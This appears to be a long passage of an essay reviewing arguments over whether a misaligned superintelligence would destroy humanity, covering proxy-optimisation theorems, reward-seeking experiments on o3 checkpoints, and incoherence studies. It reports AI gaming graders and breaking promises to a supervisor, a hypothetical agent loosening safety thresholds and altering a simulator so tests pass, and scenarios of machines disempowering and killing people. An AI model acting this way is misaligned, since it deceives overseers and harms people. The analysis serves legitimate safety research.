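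Yudkowsky similarly cautions against judging people by what they haven't done. Someone who seems not to want to rule the universe has never had a realistic chance to, so their apparent modesty proves little. Their kindness also proves little, because nobody has ever had to choose between gaining a galaxy and sparing a planet full of strangers.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that we can't rely on an AI to spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion at the time, would lose the same share of his wealth by giving away $77. He could easily afford this, but a stranger who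 asks him for $77 shouldn't expect to get it.

A stranger asking Arnault for money could offer him a biscuit in return, but Arnault can buy biscuits more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky uses this example to answer people who expect humanity to survive by trading with superintelligences. Economists since Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. This shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the weaker country's land. An AI could probably produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it.

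This convincingly answers anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone because it already has plenty, but not Christiano, who agrees that the AI would need some preference for sparing people. Yudkowsky acknowledges this need when he says that Arnault could spend $77 on a particular cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on those words. He adds that an AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

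In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up small preferences from everything they read about. They also expect that an AI's other preferences would distort any weak wish it did acquire for free people to get what they want. People who love nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise make changes it considered improvements. The wish could also go wrong without interference from other preferences. The AI might grant every human request until somebody asked for the end of the world, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

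These examples show that some kinds of slight caring would be useless or horrible, but they don't show how common those kinds are. An AI that noticed people objecting to its improvements could stop, and anyone who cared about people at all would usually treat their objections as relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares think caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. But avoiding things that people consider as bad as death is a wider target than bringing about a good future.

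### Deaths that nobody intends

All of this assumes that some AI can decide whether people live. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which nobody makes that decision, and presents it as a possibility to guard against rather than a forecast.

In the story, language models take over business correspondence and humanoid robots become common assistants. People grow fond of the robots, and several countries grant them legal rights. By 2030 robots are becoming independent workers, and they soon do almost everything better than people. They also become the main customers, so industry increasingly makes what robots want. Machines advise politicians and later hold office, and the economy does very well by the usual measures.

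In one region after another, a field then earns more under solar panels than under wheat, and food becomes scarce. Pollution that harms people but not machines gets worse, and nobody with any power has a reason to clean it up. People protest, but they have few votes and little money. The machines kill the violent protesters as pests, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

Those killings are deliberate, but no machine in the story has the goal of killing humanity. The robots could easily feed everyone. But each landowner who kept growing wheat would lose money to those who didn't, and a robot that cared about people a little might not care enough to accept the loss alone. Greenblatt gives this kind of race as one reason why weak caring might fail. Sparing people might take a billionth of the machines' combined resources, but a large share of the resources of the first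 few to try it.

A law could solve this by requiring every landowner to leave some fields for food. The robots would have to agree on it, and human groups have only sometimes managed such agreements. Christiano's claim that human survival would take few resources therefore applies to a single AI or a well-organised society of them. It has little bearing on a large number of competing AIs, even if every one of them would prefer people to live.

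### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes from not knowing what preferences training produces. Christiano expects them to be messy, with small weights on many things, because he knows of no intelligent system that reliably cares about only one goal. Soares and Yudkowsky think a small weight on the right thing is unlikely to appear by luck and probably wouldn't last if it did.

Researchers could test part of this now. They could give an AI agent a budget and a task, endanger something the task doesn't mention, and charge the agent a thousandth of its budget to protect it. They could then repeat the test with budgets ten and a hundred times larger, keeping the price at a thousandth of the budget. An agent that valued the thing in proportion to its budget would keep paying, while one that valued it at a fixed amount would stop once the price exceeded that amount.

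The agent would have to carry out the task, because it might be wrong about what it would do if asked. The commenter who mentioned peaches suggested that a model with a slight liking for the Earth might choose to save it when asked quickly, but abandon it during a long plan with many chances to reconsider. Even a good result would only cover sums that are tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares also mostly expect a young AI to lose a kind preference once it starts to examine and modify itself, so researchers would have to repeat the test on each new generation of models that earlier ones had helped design.

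## The case that the argument describes the wrong kind of machine

Some critics think the death ray argument is about a kind of machine that nobody is building. Christiano and Soares disagree about how much a superintelligence would care about people, but both picture a machine with settled preferences that it pursues as far as its power allows. Nobody writes such preferences into a modern AI. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding the answers and actions they like. The result may not have a single goal, let alone one that covers the whole world.

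### How misaligned an AI would have to be

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to inferring catastrophe from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him get many of the things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would seek power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly just shown that power is useful.

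Defenders of the argument often reply that AIs will be misaligned. But some misalignment would kill nobody, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Thorstad describes two faults that would be serious enough for the argument. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI treats the disempowerment of people as much less bad than it is. In *rapid swamping*, the AI values something else so highly that an amount it could achieve would outweigh the harm to people.

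An AI that is indifferent to people is the extreme case of one that gives them too little weight. Ruthenis holds that a slight error in an AI's goal is fatal, but a slight error in how much it values people wouldn't reduce that value to zero. For the AI to be indifferent, its goal would have to leave people out altogether. That was a natural worry when researchers imagined programmers typing in a goal by hand, but it is less natural for a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

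Swamping is harder to dismiss, because how much an AI can gain depends on its power. The AI in the earlier example loses a point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would not kill eight billion people to use the Sun alone, but with the same values it would kill them to use more than eight million stars. An AI like this could behave well for as long as its developers were able to test it.

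Thorstad doubts that training will produce values this lopsided. In an example he takes from Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself in that position, it replied that it would not infect anyone or create unnecessary harm. He grants that simple agents do learn the wrong goals. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks a system with knowledge of nearly every human subject is much less likely to make that kind of mistake, and that no known example comes close to what the argument requires.

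GPT-4o's answer shows that it could predict what people would object to. Bostrom already assumed the same ability in the AI that manipulates people's faces to make them smile. The answer is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to run the trials and its training had rewarded it for results.

### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals lead to power-seeking. The best-known theorem comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different, randomly assigned reward. A patient agent heads for the highest reward, so it avoids the off state in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice leaves the agent with more options than another, at least as many ways of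 shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

Thorstad responds by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, the same method implies that the agent will go to Dreamland 97 times in 100. So either there is an easy way to make AIs harmless, or the number of states tells us little about what a real agent will want. Thorstad leans towards the latter. He points out that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but it isn't by luck that he doesn't rob her.

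This is a good objection to relying only on a count of possible goals. The death ray argument can hold without the theorem, since it doesn't matter whether most *possible* goals are dangerous if training reliably produces dangerous ones. But its proponents then have to explain what goals training produces, and they can't do that by counting the possible ones.

### Whether anything could maximise a goal

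Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that even a machine with a goal could not pursue it without limit. His reason is the *frame problem*, which is that it is impossible to examine everything that might matter before acting. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe.

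The real world is far less tidy than chess. Heylighen argues that an AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless others. Remedies can also create new obstacles. Replacing wood with metal stops the termites but brings rust, and replacing the metal with concrete brings concrete rot. He concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could remove every obstacle.

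Animals cope because evolution has given them many separate values, such as thirst, pain and disgust, which direct their attention to what matters in each situation. These values are not combined into a single score. Heylighen thinks language models absorb a similar mixture from human writing, so the patterns that make a next step seem useful also make it morally acceptable. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory might consider exotic materials, but he puts the probability that it would propose human flesh at zero.

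Soares's broom doesn't need perfect maximisation, which Heylighen is surely right to call impossible. Its search only has to find a good action in the time available. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without examining 10⁸⁸ games, using shortcuts that have nothing to do with human morality. People have also cleared forests without first listing everything that could go wrong. The frame problem therefore shows that a capable AI needs shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts must include concern for people. They may include it in a model that has only learned to predict human text. But Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximise one score would encourage it to exploit loopholes, and reinforcement learning applies some of that pressure.

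Heylighen adds that an AI has no drive to survive or dominate, because natural selection gave animals those drives, whereas users give an AI its goals. Like Pinker's objection, this answers stories of robot rebellion, but not Veedrac's worry that a system that wants nothing could still produce dangerous plans.

### What training leaves in the machine

A developer who rewards an AI for making paperclips won't necessarily get an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the common belief that training yields a model that fully satisfies its objective. They argue that the belief is almost certainly false for any real system, and they divide the shortfall into three parts:

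shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible behaviour. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will be used in. Optimisation error arises because training stops before reaching the best network. None of these can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero.

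Estimation error is the most troubling of them, because it changes the objective the model learns. For example, a vision system that has mostly seen insects on leaves may learn to associate leaves with insects and then fail to recognise a beetle on a carpet. More training on the same pictures would not correct this.

A critic of the death ray argument could cite all of this in support, but Maier and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They treat the shortfall as a further source of misalignment, in addition to the gap between the objective and what the developers wanted. They expect strong optimisation to make both gaps dangerous and eventually to cause a loss of human control. Since nobody can tell in advance when this would happen, they call for a limit on optimisation, perhaps by stopping training early or keeping models smaller.

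The conclusion also requires the premise that a model that fails to maximise its training objective maximises something else. Such a model might not maximise anything, and its mistakes could be plain errors rather than signs of a different objective.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for a way to tell these cases apart. They ran models on the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

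error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose a gun's shots land on average 3 metres to the left of the target, with a typical scatter of 4 metres. The average squared miss is 9 + 16 = 25, and the scatter accounts for 16/25, or 64 per cent. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence, because it would keep missing in the same direction.

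The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included repairing real software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The models usually attempted each at least 30 times. On every task where the researchers could measure incoherence, it rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time.

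Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained the pattern. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, but this effect was small compared with that of natural variation in the length of attempts.

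Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal.

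This is some of the critics' best evidence, because extinction by side effect requires many steps in the same direction. An AI that errs in a different direction on each attempt is unlikely to cover a planet with factories. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter, so it can rise even when bias and scatter both fall. If the gun's bias shrank to 1 metre and its scatter to 2, incoherence would rise from 64 to 80 per cent, although the gun would be far more accurate.

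Scatter is also easier to correct than bias. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Claude's copies did something similar when they checked one another's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Hägele and colleagues point out that this kind of correction is often impractical outside mathematics, because an agent can't take back an action in the world and try again.

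A more serious limitation is that nearly all these tasks had a definite right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched it fairly well. They worry that if the objective is wrong, the resulting bias would make up most of the remaining error as models improve and other errors shrink. The death ray argument is about that situation, so the study does not settle the argument's central case.

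### Training that favours a general goal

Reinforcement learning might produce a more unified goal than the critics expect. An AI that has to pass thousands of different tests could learn thousands of separate habits, or it could learn to work out what the automated grader scoring its work will reward, and then do that. Researchers call the second possibility *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that decides against cheating only because a grader would probably detect it is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

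Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the alternative, while the other version reversed these preferences. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that both copies wrote code in the style they had learned their grader preferred.

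The researchers first described only one party's preference, but the models inferred that everyone else shared it. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences solved the problem. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described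 a grader and company leaders who wanted opposite things. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | When the grader rewards finishing the task | When the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. This counts against Heylighen's picture, in which values from human writing guide every step, and against using GPT-4o's good answer about tumours to predict how it would act. In Thorstad's terms, the goal of winning a grader's approval had swamped the promise. But breaking a promise during a coding task is very far from sacrificing humanity, and the study can't show how much more the model would give up for approval.

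Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. They also found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 finding on checkpoints of another open model, Olmo 3, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

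Theory might help explain such differences between models. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A separate toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task. A trick that works only on that task could earn up to 1,000 rewards. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can earn at most ten rewards, but pleasing the grader can still earn 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare.

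Doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and it would earn just as many rewards wherever the grader judged correctly. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only from the grader's mistakes, so better graders should weaken the pressure towards it. A reward-seeker is also not quite the machine in the death ray story, because its goal concerns a grader's verdict, and a good mark might be enough to satisfy that goal. It would become that machine if it tried to secure the verdict for ever by taking control of the grading process, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues mention but didn't test.

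### Observations that would favour each side

Investigators could gather evidence on this dispute by rerunning failed tasks, including those from incidents with deployed agents. If they restored the starting conditions and ran the agent a hundred times, widely scattered results would support the critics. The argument would be stronger if the agent kept reaching the same unwanted result, especially if it found a new route whenever someone blocked the old one.

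Researchers could also repeat the Hot Mess measurements with a deliberately flawed score. They might reward coding agents for passing tests that ignore a feature users need, then see what happens to that feature as the agents improve. If Heylighen and Thorstad are right, better models should increasingly protect the feature because they understand why people want it. If the feature suffers in the same way on every run, and more with each new model, training is producing the kind of optimiser they doubt.

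The most useful evidence on reward-seeking would come from other companies' training runs, with checkpoints from before and after safety training. If grader-following rose more in training with more varied tasks, and the rise survived safety training, that would suggest developers are unintentionally building a general goal. More results like the one on Olmo would suggest that o3 was unusual. Researchers could test for swamping by steadily raising the reward a model is offered for breaking a promise. A model that refused a small reward but accepted a large one would need monitoring as its opportunities grew.

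## Whether features left out of a goal end at their worst values

Even if training does produce an optimiser with one settled goal, the death ray argument still needs a reason why the optimiser would ruin what the goal omits rather than leave it unchanged. The usual reason comes from Stuart Russell's comment *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online discussion of "the myth of AI". Russell imagined a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, and wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

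*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, quotes the remark and connects it to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. By that theorem, when the score and all the limits are linear, a best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. For example, a farmer with ten hectares who earns slightly more per hectare from wheat than from barley will plant ten hectares of wheat and no barley.

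Russell wrote that features left out of a goal will "often" end at "extreme" values, which need not be the worst ones. A computer chip factory needs air far cleaner than human lungs do, so an AI whose goal mentioned only chips might make the air extremely clean, which people would welcome. Concluding that omitted features end at their worst values also requires the premise that the things people value compete for the same resources.

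### A world with a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds that premise into a model. The model describes the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature people value. Higher numbers are better, and each has a lower bound. Every state requires resources, and raising any feature requires more of them. Only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. The AI maximises a proxy that rises with some of the features and ignores the others.

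They prove that if the AI pushes its proxy as high as it can go and the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state. If an unmentioned feature were still above its bound, the AI could lower it a little without changing the proxy score. That would free resources, which the AI could use to increase something the proxy does count. The score would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum. The proof holds however the AI searches, because it concerns only the state where the search ends.

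Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that chooses what to show its users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers give the system a proxy made of revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, the total of all four values rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The total eventually falls whichever two features the designers choose.

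A site that starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being has a total of 18. By moving some resources towards the proxy, the system can bring all four to 5, for the highest possible total of 20. If it keeps going and no feature can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1.

### Happiness and beauty

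The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model with an even smaller example. People care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the value of the world is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and the limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each extra unit of happiness or beauty doubles what that feature uses up. The best world has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, which is then also the total. This is worse than a world that started at (3, 3) with a total of 6, but slightly better than one that started at (2, 2) with a total of 4.

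Most of the harm can come very late in the optimisation. The world at (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units available, so the AI can raise happiness to 4 without touching beauty, which brings the total to 6. Raising happiness from 4 to 4.25 then uses up all the beauty. An AI that stopped at 94 per cent of the highest possible score could therefore have left beauty alone. The theorem doesn't guarantee this order, since an AI that doesn't value beauty might destroy it at the start.

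### What a small weight does

Neth doesn't consider a proxy that gives beauty a little weight, but his numbers extend easily to that case. Let the AI maximise x + εy, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. As long as the answer leaves some beauty, the AI does best when

2ˣ = 20 ÷ (1 + ε) and 2ʸ = 20ε ÷ (1 + ε)

| Weight on beauty (ε) | Happiness | Beauty | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
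| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

The threshold is 1/19 because, when beauty is at 0 and happiness at 4.25, adding a small amount of beauty takes a nineteenth of the resources needed to add the same amount of happiness. If the AI gives beauty less weight than that, it produces none. Above the threshold the outcome improves quickly, and an AI that cares half as much about beauty as it should loses less than 3 per cent of the best total.

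The improvement depends on the curve in resource use. If each unit of happiness or beauty used one unit of resources from a budget of ten, the AI would be in the farmer's position, and any weight below 1 on beauty would leave it at 0. The threshold also depends on how much of the budget the neglected feature uses. If beauty used a thousandth as much as in Neth's example, a weight of about one in 20,000 would be enough to preserve some. This is essentially Christiano's reason for thinking that a very slight concern for people might save them. Proxies that include every feature but weigh them wrongly can also fail in other ways.

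An AI might also care more about the first bit of beauty than about later bits. If its proxy is x + ε√y, some beauty survives however small ε is, because the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero. But when ε is 0.01, beauty ends at only about 0.009. A proxy of x + 0.01 × ln y, which treats the complete loss of beauty as infinitely bad, leaves about 0.17. Diminishing returns can therefore keep a feature above its lower bound but still leave too little of it to be useful. For example, everyone would die if the world had only a hundredth of its present oxygen.

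Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar result for an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of a job when its evaluators check only some of them. Wang and Huang assume that the agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designers really want. The agent never puts more effort into an unchecked aspect than the designers would choose, and usually puts in less. It puts some effort into every aspect if the first bit of effort is productive enough. Otherwise it may abandon some entirely.

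Suppose a job has two equally important aspects, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation accounts for 90 per cent of the agent's motivation. If the evaluators check only one aspect and reward it at its true importance, the other gets about 1 per cent of the effort instead of half. Its quality is still 14 per cent of what the designers wanted, because the first bit of effort improves quality the most.

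Wang and Huang took their approach from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees paid for measurable tasks neglect their other tasks. Neglect is milder than the destruction that the death ray argument predicts. A coding agent that puts no effort into documentation doesn't write any, but it also doesn't delete existing documentation. It would delete it only if that released something the agent could use, as lowering a feature always does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

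For a small weight to protect a feature, it also has to be on the feature itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI learns in training to care about a measurable proxy for people's well-being instead of the well-being itself. Similarly, an AI that gave weight to survey answers about beauty could satisfy that goal by changing the answers.

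### Whether the final state is worse than the first

The theorem about lower bounds doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since people might care very little about what was lost. They therefore add a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*. If we ignore the lower bounds, then for any level of value, the states that are within the cost limit and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the cost limit or make the world worse than the chosen level.

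Under this condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that this result is not guaranteed without Compactness.

Neth thinks Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how far features can fall. His own example satisfies the condition, yet people who start at (2, 2) end up slightly better off because beauty can't go below 0. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible score. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of worlds and the harm the AI does stay the same, but Compactness no longer holds.

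His objection matters for the death ray argument because the number of living people can't fall below zero, which is extinction. A theorem about features that can fall without limit is therefore of little use here.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every best possible world to have at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts all of these features at their lower bounds, so the AI never reaches a best possible world. *Actual Balance* requires some unmentioned feature to be above its lower bound today, and every possible world where that feature hits the bound to be worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

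Both conditions can also hold for measures of value with a worst score, because Minimal Balance depends only on which worlds are best and Actual Balance only on how worlds rank. In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best world has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), since no world without beauty has a total above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Neth measures loss relative to the best world separately from loss relative to the start. Maximising happiness alone leaves people 2.40 worse off than in the best world, wherever they start. Compared with the start, they lose 1.75 from (3, 3) and gain 0.25 from (2, 2).

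Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because little is left to prove once someone grants that losing a feature entirely would make things worse than they are now and that the AI will take that feature to its lower bound. It is still helpful, because the first claim is obviously true of breathable air. No amount of happiness, beauty or advertising revenue would compensate people for having nothing to breathe. A sceptic therefore has to deny that the AI would take the air to its lower bound, which means attacking the assumptions behind the original theorem.

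### When the theorem applies

The most questionable assumption is that every good feature uses up resources the AI could put toward its goal. It fails for features that help with that goal. Imagine that pleasant surroundings make people in Neth's example more productive up to a point, so that a level y of beauty uses up (y − 2)² resources instead of 2ʸ. An AI that maximises only happiness now chooses y = 2, where beauty uses the fewest resources. That is well above beauty's lower bound, though still well below the 5.26 that would be best for people.

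People might be useful to an AI in the same way, but only until it found a replacement for whatever they supplied, as people did for horses. A more capable AI should find more replacements, so this protection is weakest against the powerful AIs the argument is about. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between large and tiny effects on the goal, so it applies even when the AI gains very little.

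Features can also rise together without one helping the other. Cities with more hospitals may also have more parks, but an AI that maximises hospitals could build them on the parks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation in ordinary conditions doesn't show that maximising one thing will maximise the other. It adds that this doesn't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes matters worse. Neth thinks the theorem helps explain why such correlations break down. Hospitals and parks can grow together while a city has empty land, but when the land runs out, more of one means less of the other.

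The AI must also be able to convert a feature its goal leaves out into one its goal includes. This is automatic when the features share a budget, but a real AI may have no way to convert a lake into computing time. Neth accepts that an AI's lack of control could prevent the damage, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post, disputes Russell's remark on different grounds. It argues that an optimiser will choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. A real AI might have to allow for undiscovered physics or distant rivals, so it would prefer changes it could reverse and would learn more before using up the solar system. One commenter replied that a bigger telescope would help it learn, and building one might use up much of the Earth. The post also concedes that the AI could store everyone's DNA and then regard killing people as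 reversible. The AI's uncertainty therefore seems more likely to delay human extinction than to prevent it.

Asking for an ordinary amount of something looks like a more promising escape. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a factory AI that should make 15 widgets, when taking over the world would let it make 10⁶⁰. If its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, it has no use for world domination as a way to make more. But its expected score is

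−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

so it also gains by making output more predictable. If ordinary production averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected score is −4. Taking control of the suppliers might cut the deviation to 0.1 and raise the score to −0.01. Like Soares's broom, the AI has a reason to push the variance to an extreme even though the target is ordinary.

The theorems all describe the long-run state an AI approaches if it optimises without limit. They don't establish how quickly it gets there or how much it destroys on the way. Neth thinks it would be foolish to hope that proxies will fail only after everyone is dead. But a real AI that stops well short of the maximum may do none of the damage, as the world that paused at (4, 2) illustrates. The theorems support Ruthenis only if a superintelligence would get close to the maximum.

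### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an AI that keeps every feature left out of its goal unchanged. In their model, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true value. They acknowledge that it is very hard to hold a large and unknown set of features constant, which was also the problem with impact penalties.

Their other remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resources used when the feature rises slightly. At (4, 2), beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so moving resources back to beauty would increase true value. If people always put the most and the least sensitive features in the proxy, and the AI holds everything else constant, resources keep moving to where they add the most true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process ends at the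 best possible state, which in Neth's example is (3.32, 3.32).

If the AI doesn't hold the other features constant, it has to be reasonably efficient. An AI that would destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness could do terrible harm before anyone corrected it, and only switching it off at once would guarantee a result. The AI also has to change the world slowly compared with the time between corrections. A superintelligence that could remake a continent between two meetings of its overseers would be too fast, much as the beam outran the engineer's targeting system.

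Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every feature and know how much each one contributes to true value at every moment. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They could use several proxies together, but all of them might miss something that nobody can measure.

Developers already change proxies in a crude way. Maier and colleagues describe how modern systems go through several stages of training, each with a different objective. But new omissions may appear faster than developers can correct them. Wang and Huang point out that every pair of tools an agent can use may interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the share of pairs that evaluators check will shrink unless their budget grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

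### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the AI maximise it until things start to get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They only have to notice whether value is rising or falling, not measure it exactly. An AI stopped at (4, 2) would have raised the total from 4 to 6 without any loss of beauty.

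*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some theoretical support for stopping optimisation early. It proves "Goldilocks' Law", which states that, under mild conditions, even when designers can convey very little about what they want, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will leave them better off than they were without the AI. The proof doesn't give designers a way to find that level. Holding an AI to it also limits the good the AI can do, and the paper leaves open whether continually updating the proxy would avoid this loss.

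People may not notice the decline in time. The effects of optimisation can be delayed, and Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile rival could make things worse while the AI is helping, or hide harm the AI is doing. A more capable AI may also produce work that is harder to judge. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of ability, an agent gains more by making evaluation harder than by doing better work. Even when people notice the decline, the method works only if the AI lets them switch it off.

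Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a decline could stay hidden. An electricity company tells a coding agent to reduce the number of power cuts and to keep its code passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns of equipment, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of cuts, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Every figure the company watches improves or holds steady while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, so the managers have no reason to stop the agent until the blackout happens.

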